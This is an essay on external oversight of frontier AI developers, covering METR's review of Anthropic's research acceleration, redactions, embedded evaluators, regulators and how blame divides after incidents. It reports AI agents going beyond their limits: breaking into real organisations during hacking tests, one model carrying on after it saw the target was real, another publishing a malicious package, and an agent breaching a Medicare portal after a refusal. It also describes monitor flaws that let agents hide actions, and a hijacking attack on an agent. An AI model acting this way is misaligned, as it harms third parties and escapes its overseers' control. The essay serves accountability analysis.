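Anthropic's policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" this.

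METR's findings of 5 November closely match the second route. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main estimates and METR's reservations about them.

| What the policy asks | What METR found | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at twice the earlier pace | About 2 times overall, and 1.9 times on Anthropic's benchmark index | The overall figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3; the index covers tasks that are easy to check |
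| A substantial part due to automation | About 80% of the acceleration due to AI | METR calls this figure very uncertain |
| Greater acceleration likely | No sign of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months | METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times, and it is not confident |

The first row depends on which earlier pace is used as the baseline. METR compared current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Under its policy, Anthropic also considers the fastest sustained progress it had made without significant help from AI. If that pace was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the acceleration on the index would be 1.9 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.6 times, which is below the threshold.

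The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. The policy itself distinguishes researchers' productivity from the pace of progress. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for an experiment to finish.

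People who have read the evidence disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but based her view on its report and Anthropic's policy, thinks it "has already been crossed", as thezvi quotes her. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed it, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. According to Zinner, METR adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

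The dispute is partly about what Anthropic told the public. The public version of its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave an estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's own indicators. "Less than 2" was therefore accurate for that indicator, but it concealed how close the company was to its threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

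Anthropic then decided for itself that it had met the threshold, and announced this in a prospectus amendment of 10 November. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had published an assessment that Mythos 5.2 alone did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model, while the announcement concerns where the company's research is heading.

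METR's findings therefore make it plausible, but do not prove, that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own forecasts were enough to meet the threshold. Acting on a forecast is sensible here because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. Anthropic admitted in an earlier amendment that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the company's argument about this risk for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up greatly before AI fully automated it.

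Outsiders cannot check the forecasts because Anthropic redacted them, along with other evidence. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stood in relation to its policy. Zinner, writing on 12 November, found no announcement of the company's decision outside the prospectus, and found that the policy page had not changed since August.

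Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Under its policy, the company instead plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and risk reports that outsiders review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

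After the announcement, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. The company had disclosed its six-week delay two weeks before the announcement, so the delay cannot have been a response to it. The 14-day wait came afterwards and addresses the use of new models to speed up research, but the policy did not require it. Anthropic has said it will postpone pretraining again if its safety and security are not good enough by January. OpenAI already has a newer model on the market, so that decision will test Anthropic's caution more than the first delay did.

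## Whether outsiders can check and stop a developer

Anthropic decided for itself that it had reached its threshold for accelerated research, and outsiders cannot see the forecasts behind that decision. To check a developer's decision, outsiders have to see the evidence and judge whether the work is safe enough. They also need the power to stop the work if it isn't. A building inspector usually has all three powers, since she can enter the site, compare the work with a code and order the builders to stop. In frontier AI, the developer still holds most of these powers, especially in the United States and Britain.

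| Power | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the evidence | The developer chooses whom to admit; states receive some reports; Congress and courts can demand records | The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents and access to a model | The developer admits AISI by agreement |
| Judging it | The developer decides; evaluators and a federal testing centre can disagree | The AI Office, for models covered by the AI Act | The developer decides; AISI can disagree |
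| Stopping the work | The developer, or a court at a plaintiff's request | The Commission can restrict a model or remove it from the European market | The developer; AISI has no such power |

American states have begun to sue AI developers, though going to court is slow. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". The state still has to prove its claims, and it learned of the attack only afterwards.

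### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic shows how much outsiders can learn when a developer lets them in. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

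Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models, training records, staff numbers, surveys, and data on how much code its staff and agents produced. METR also held about 15 interviews, within an agreed scope that excluded the most sensitive topics. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's account of this access. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration met METR often, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. METR could hardly have understood the records without this help, but it relied on the company it was reviewing to supply and explain them. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

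METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. An acceleration of 1.9 times means a score rising by 10 points a year before October 2025 was rising by 19 points a year afterwards. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the lower figure would not be evidence against the higher one.

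METR also drew on interviews and other internal evidence for its overall estimate that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3). Brinsa notes that most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project held this view.

If the pace doubled and AI supplied about 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It was less sure about other explanations, and thought causes besides AI had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said AI mostly assisted them and rarely made research contributions entirely on its own.

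An outsider with only the public models could easily have missed the change. thezvi points out that someone could read those models as showing steady progress except for one jump, with Mythos. The Indian Express reports that METR also had scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's estimate, in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's was higher because it included newer models.

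METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, so confirmation bias is unlikely to explain the estimate.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the removed information. METR published its main conclusions about risk without restriction, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and a detailed description of the data it had seen.

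METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the removed material was hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, as Infobae reports. This reliance matters more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Another team might have reached 1.4 from the same records, and readers of the public report cannot tell whether that team would have been wrong.

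Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions in his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces. The causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive, and he worried about giving rivals a roadmap. He argued that faster rivals would worsen the risk METR was investigating, and said the company was still weighing the advantages and disadvantages.

The safety reason is serious, because if Anthropic has found a much better way to train models, describing it publicly could give it to developers with weaker safeguards. But almost any detailed evidence of fast progress could help a rival, so the same reason could justify removing nearly all of that evidence. The commercial reason would justify the same deletions, so a reader cannot tell which of the two led Anthropic to cut a given passage.

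Someone outside the industry could read the full report without publishing it. thezvi wants Congress to do this, using a subpoena if necessary to get it. A second evaluator bound to secrecy could check whether METR's conclusions follow from its evidence. Either way, the public still couldn't check the work, but would no longer depend on one organisation's reading of it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

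METR's review began before Amodei promised in September to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The companies then had to agree on terms with the evaluators, and both had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they were worried about leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

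On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Its six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The team does not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

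Anthropic cannot veto what this team concludes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are better than those of the acceleration review, which let Anthropic remove anything not already public. How much better depends on the categories. If one of them covers research methods, the next report could have gaps in the same places.

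No other evaluator has such terms yet. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only organisation at the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

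OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research has a team of six spending four months assessing the four safety-case claims about subversion. METR is studying alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire is examining what happens inside models during training. ITPro reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

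These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. She says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, which could silence the employees with the most worrying things to report.

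Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor was off for a weekend, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo could not find the records, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it works badly when OpenAI controls the evidence.

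Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not leave so many decisions to OpenAI. The article also reports that METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than the alignment assessment METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. thezvi calls the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to let evaluators in.

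Apollo can now explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, which is better than what OpenAI allowed in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several flaws, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers were not allowed to disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in the safeguards it uses, but the researchers had not verified this when they published.

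Access is also of limited use if outsiders have too few people to examine the material. In the Hugging Face investigation, three people had to analyze tens of thousands of messages, so they gave much of the work to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### What public testing bodies can do

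A government body needs no invitation from a developer if the law gives it a right to enter. Of the three main public bodies, only the EU's has this right. The staff and funding figures below date from 2024 and 2025, so they are only a rough guide to each body's current size.

| | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
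| Staff | A small part of the federal standards agency | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125, including lawyers and policy specialists |
| Money | Up to $10 million to set up its predecessor | About £66 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Can demand it |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Through the Commission, on the European market |

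OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, can do when a company cooperates. CAISI staff found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. They first thought OpenAI's other protections made the weaknesses useless to an attacker. Then they combined the weaknesses with a method for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

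OpenAI presents this as a success for voluntary testing, and outsiders did find something the company had missed. But both sides wanted the product to be secure. An agreement that the company can leave gives a testing body little help in the harder case, when it wants the company to delay a profitable model. AISI has more money but the same difficulty. It found that Astra would sometimes attack targets outside its instructions, but it had no power to stop OpenAI from releasing the model.

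Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk.

These powers are only four months old, and the Commission's record with other technology companies suggests it may use them slowly. Its first fine under the EU's law on online platforms, against the social network X in December 2025, came almost two years after it opened the case. A developer can replace its best model several times in two years. The powers may also not cover models a company uses only internally.

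### How independent the evaluators are

METR accepts free use of models but no payment from any developer it reviews, and its inquiry at OpenAI followed this policy. Donors fund it, and METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, around seven times what Congress had allowed for setting up the American testing centre. According to Anthropic, an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets that standard. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also due to evaluate Anthropic's models. It is harder for Accenture to show that it meets the standard, because it earns money by helping companies adopt AI systems, including Claude.

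METR depends on developers mainly for access. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, but nobody can evaluate an unreleased closed model without its developer's cooperation. An evaluator that expects to need that cooperation again has a reason to soften its criticism of the developer.

METR's record at Anthropic is reassuring on this point. In May, METR published its criticism of the company's February risk report, along with an updated review that covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic still gave METR its highest level of access five months later, and METR then criticised the August report as well. But this is one evaluator and one company, Anthropic had just called for more outside scrutiny, and a company with more to hide might choose a less critical evaluator.

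The companies' fear of leaks is at least partly justified. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target.

Few organisations can do this work. METR reviews both Anthropic and OpenAI, works with AISI and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. If METR overlooks a type of risk, regulators may overlook it too, because they get help from the same people who advised the companies.

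Amodei's comparison with bank supervision is weakest on the outsiders' independence and power. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisor, who works for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR's team has a desk and a laptop inside Anthropic, but Anthropic chose the team and can ignore its advice.

A government could separate these roles without hiring hundreds of specialists. Britain's financial regulator can order an outside review of a firm, choose the reviewer itself and make the firm pay. Under a similar rule for AI, the developer would pay for the review but could not pick a lenient reviewer or refuse a strict one. The reviewer would report to an authority that could see the unredacted evidence. That authority would need its own legal power to halt training if the evidence was alarming enough.

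## How responsibility divides among developers, contractors, researchers and governments

METR can disagree with Anthropic but cannot stop it, so the company that wants to build a model still decides whether to go ahead. People who want to give some of this work to someone else usually choose a party because it creates the risk, is best able to reduce it, or profits from the risky activity. Philosophers use similar grounds to divide the cost of climate change among countries.

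### Creating a risk, reducing it and profiting from it

A factory owner who poisons a river should clean it up, since the people downstream had no say in it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave more weight to the ability to prevent harm. He wanted the law to place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party would then have a reason to avoid the next one. Responsibility can also follow profit, since it is unfair for a company to keep the gains from a risky activity and leave the losses to strangers.

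For most safeguards, all three grounds support giving the work to the developer. OpenAI, for example, trained the models that attacked Hugging Face, was the only party that could retrain them, and hoped to earn money from models like them.

Responsibility for testing by public bodies is harder to assign. A government may be the better tester because it has no model to sell and may know things about weapons that it cannot share with a company. But developers create the need for the tests and profit from the models, which suggests that they should pay. Britain already funds its Financial Conduct Authority this way, through fees from the firms it supervises. Taxpayers, however, fund AISI's budget of about £66 million a year. That is about 0.1% of what Anthropic raised when it listed its shares, so a levy on frontier developers would cost them little. The levy would have to be compulsory, because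 a company could otherwise influence the tests by threatening to withdraw its money.

Only governments can make an international agreement, no matter how much of the risk companies create. A company cannot bind a foreign rival or inspect its data centres. Governments also profit from AI, which complicates their role as regulators. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* reports that Australia wants leading AI companies to build data centres there while it prepares to regulate them.

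Basic research, such as work on how to tell what goal a model has learned, benefits every developer once someone publishes it, so a company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit and will probably fund too little. Universities have many of the people who could do this research but lack frontier models and the computing power to study them. A sensible division would have developers provide money and access, and let someone else choose the projects.

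Assigning responsibility by ability alone can also burden people who had nothing to do with the danger. It would be unfair, for example, to make the volunteers who maintain open-source software responsible for catching other people's AI agents.

### The problem of many hands

These grounds help to assign work in advance. After a failure, it can be hard to say who neglected the work. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in government, where so many officials contribute to what is done that nobody seems responsible for the result.

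Thompson judged responsibility person by person, asking whether someone's action or omission helped to cause the outcome and whether they had an excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have found out, and it is not enough to say that somebody else would have done the same. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because that may punish someone who could not have known about the decision. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that lets each person in it escape.

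Judging people one by one also shows that one person's blame does not reduce another's. If two guards each fail to check a gate because each assumes the other has done it, neither is only half to blame.

### The tests that Irregular ran

The clearest example involves Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that AI developers hire to test how well their models can hack. In 2026, models from four developers broke into real organisations during Irregular's tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed all four disclosures concerned the same issue. However, OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and AISI ran its own July tests.

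| Developer | What happened | Made public | How the developer described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three models broke into three organisations, in six runs | 30 July | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular |
| OpenAI | A model broke into a real website | 4 August | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | A model exploited a weakness in another company's service | 5 August | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
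| Google | Gemini broke into three companies' systems | 18 September | An inadvertent break-in during testing |

The number of victims may be smaller than the table suggests, because models from several developers attacked the same website. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers invented a company name for the test without realising that it matched a real domain. Irregular blames "human oversight" and says the whole issue came from a single test scenario.

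Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three scenarios, and the matching name explains only one. In another, Mythos 5 found instructions to install a software package that did not exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model could not reach its intended target and scanned roughly 9,000 others until it found one it could break into. The common cause of all three was the tests' internet connection. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been set up for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

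Thompson's questions have fairly clear answers here. Irregular provided test machines that were connected to the internet, and Anthropic told its models in their instructions that there was no connection. Neither company knew this was false, but an engineer at either could have found out by trying to open a public web page from a test machine. Anthropic admits that both companies could have checked the internet access and monitored the tests as they ran.

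Irregular says that developers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, and that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's rate was even lower. The short deadlines and low rates help explain why people reading the logs missed the break-ins, but they do not excuse the failure to test the connection beforehand. If the developers' release schedules left no time for that test, the developers also share the blame for its omission.

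Some of the fault lies with the models, which only their developers can correct. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. The research model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic rightly warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents, but the incidents are hard to reconcile with Irregular's view that its own shows nothing notable about any model's behaviour. AzerNEWS' *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches* relays a finding by the publication Effort that the attacks stopped once engineers told the models not to attack real systems. Better instructions would have helped, but developers also need models that stop when the instructions are wrong.

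When one customer found a problem, Irregular also had a duty to warn the others, which no single customer could do. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether other customers were affected. Google's case became public six weeks later.

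Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This approach helps prevent accidents when both companies take it, because each then checks the connection even if the other has promised to. It would work poorly for deciding who compensates the victims, because a careless contractor would pay nothing.

Better records would make Thompson's questions easier to answer. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a customer should be able to find out months later whether its tests used a faulty configuration. The testing company would have to record what it ran, how it set up the test and who approved it. Irregular's public account is less precise, and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted by The Record, criticises it for giving no dates and naming nobody responsible for the repairs.

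### The responsibility gap

When many people contribute to a harm, good enough records can identify them. But records might not solve a problem that the German philosopher Andreas Matthias described in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The maker of a learning machine doesn't write all the rules it follows, and the machine may change through experience. If it then does something that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, Matthias thought, it would be unfair to blame either of them. Society would have to give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

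The main reply is that, to be responsible, people need to foresee only the kind of harm, not the particular event. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground cannot know which child it will bite, but is still to blame for the bite. Likewise, a developer is to blame if it knows that an agent built to hack may attack whatever it can reach, even if it cannot predict which server the agent will attack.

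This reply goes too far if it defines the kind of harm as broadly as "the model may do something bad", because then every harm is foreseeable and the condition is always met. The description has to be specific enough to suggest a precaution. An engineer who reads that "agents may use any open connection" knows to close the connections, but she can't act on "agents may cause harm". A gap in responsibility could remain if a model failed in a way that nobody had reason to guard against.

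Another reply is that people can accept responsibility in advance for things they cannot fully control, as a ship's captain does. A developer that cannot predict its model can still choose whether to run it. That choice makes the developer answerable for repairing the damage, even if it would be unfair to call anyone there careless. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) makes a related point by separating gaps in blame from gaps in people's ability to explain what happened, in officials' accountability to the public, and in willingness to take on duties beforehand. A parliament could still require a company to explain its conduct even if a court might be unable to blame one of its engineers.

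Most of the blame can be assigned in each of the Irregular incidents, because the danger was obvious. The developers had asked their models to break into computers, with the usual safeguards off, so the models could be expected to attack any computer within reach. On 16 October, three American agencies published guidance advising operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guidance is voluntary and came too late to show what developers knew in the spring, but anyone who ignores it now will find it even harder to claim that the next such failure was unforeseeable.

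### The Medicare files

In the second case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia, and nobody had asked it to do any hacking. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. The files held aggregated statistics and internal program data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

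After reviewing billions of test and training runs, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after the break-in. OpenAI told the government 29 days later, at 2.42 am on 10 September, by emailing an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the message about 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email. That was 92 days after the break-in, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI told anyone in the government.

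OpenAI's staff had seen an agent obtain forbidden internet access in late May, weeks before the breach. Even if nobody predicted an attack on this particular portal, it was foreseeable that an agent would work around a refusal. Obvious precautions included blocking the agent's access to the live internet or stopping it after a refusal. The responsibility gap also cannot explain the 29 days after OpenAI recorded the breach, when the only decisions left were for people to make.

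Services Australia also contributed to the breach. Its security fell short of current good practice, according to HeadTopics, and it checked its inbox for security tips only once a day. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that ministers ordered departments to review their outdated systems. A more secure portal might have stopped the agent. These weaknesses don't excuse OpenAI, but the government owed its citizens better protection of their files from any intruder.

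The law did not require OpenAI to report the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament in October that the decision to tell the government was theirs, and that they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that its response was not good enough. He also said that new real-time monitoring had let OpenAI tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Developers can therefore build tools that would have prevented the earlier delay, although nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed how well its monitoring works.

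On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. It plans to create a regulator that can test models and impose large penalties, and to require companies to report incidents within a time limit it has not yet set. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies that report promptly should receive some protection from penalties, which would give them less reason to hide incidents. The government kept the review's findings private, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so outsiders cannot see how it judged its own agencies.

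The government will also consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. A company would be guilty if its model caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone intended or predicted the particular act, so the offence would turn the main reply to Matthias into law. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. The offence's effect would depend on what counts as reasonable steps. A careful company could be convicted because of bad luck if the standard were vague, and a careless one could escape conviction by filling in forms if the standard were a checklist. California has already barred companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy in civil cases.

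### What researchers inside companies owe

Employees are often the first who could know that something is wrong. Their most basic duty is to say so, because speaking up is a small burden compared with the possible harm, and nobody else may have the evidence. The staff who handled OpenAI's alert of 27 June needed to understand what they were looking at and have the authority to stop the run.

Refusing is a stronger step. An engineer who doubts that a test is sealed should decline to start it until someone has checked, even if a colleague would start it instead. Refusing to help build more capable models at all is harder, and one person's refusal may change nothing, but a group's refusal can have more effect. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract.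 The Pentagon then found other suppliers, and the project continued without Google.

Someone who resigns can usually speak more freely and shows that they mean what they say. Jacob Coxon, for example, gave up his position at Anthropic in September 2026 to warn that AI could kill everyone. But people who leave lose their access, and what they know quickly goes out of date. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an organisation can become worse at correcting itself if its keenest critics leave first. A general duty to resign would therefore be unwise. The case for leaving is much stronger when staying would mean helping to mislead the public or taking part in work the researcher believes is reckless.

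Disclosing secrets can harm people as well as protect them. In a 1981 article on engineers in large organisations, the philosopher Richard De George argued that an employee may go public when the danger is serious, they have told their superiors, and they have tried every channel inside the company. He thought they had a duty to do so only if they also had documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to believe that disclosure would prevent the harm. These conditions protect companies from rumours, but they suit slow dangers better than fast ones. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for only three days, which is hardly enough time to try every internal channel. Someone who sees an attack in progress should be able to warn the victim or an authority at once, and the warning doesn't have to include details of how the attack works.

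### How far the law protects them

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected those employees of frontier developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone senior in the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report.

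SB 53's protections for whistleblowers may not cover an engineer outside the safety teams, and would not cover most contractors' staff. The law also does not protect employees who go to a newspaper, which many of the sources for November's account of unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI apparently did. Other California law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

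OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak illustrates the difficulty. An employee in his position who sued under SB 53 would first have to show that a protected warning contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A general warning that models are becoming harder to monitor, however important, might not count as a warning about a specific danger.

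European law is broader, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, including reports from contractors and former staff. They also protect people who go public in some circumstances, such as when there is imminent danger. These rules will probably help few employees in San Francisco. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect both employees and contractors across the United States. This modest reform could help the public whichever view of AI risk turns out to be right.

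### What independent researchers can do without access

Researchers outside the companies cannot examine an unreleased model, so it makes little sense to blame them for missing its capabilities. But they can do a lot with open models. A university could afford many experiments like those in Anthropic's study of automated alignment research, which used small models. It could also reproduce published results, write better tests for deception, and study whether a monitor that works on one model also works on another.

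Public models are useful to researchers too, though companies' terms of use can make probing them risky. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who look for flaws in good faith and report them responsibly. Developers give up very little by making this promise, and they get free testing.

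Outsiders can also draw common standards from individual failures. In October, 499 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked in an open letter that everyone who builds or tests models capable of hacking disconnect them from the internet by default. InfoCom reports that they also called for an international body to set containment standards and for a public record of incidents. The signatories did not need access to any company's models to see that the summer's tests had lacked basic precautions. But they cannot make anyone follow their advice, and they would need inside information to know whether a developer had.

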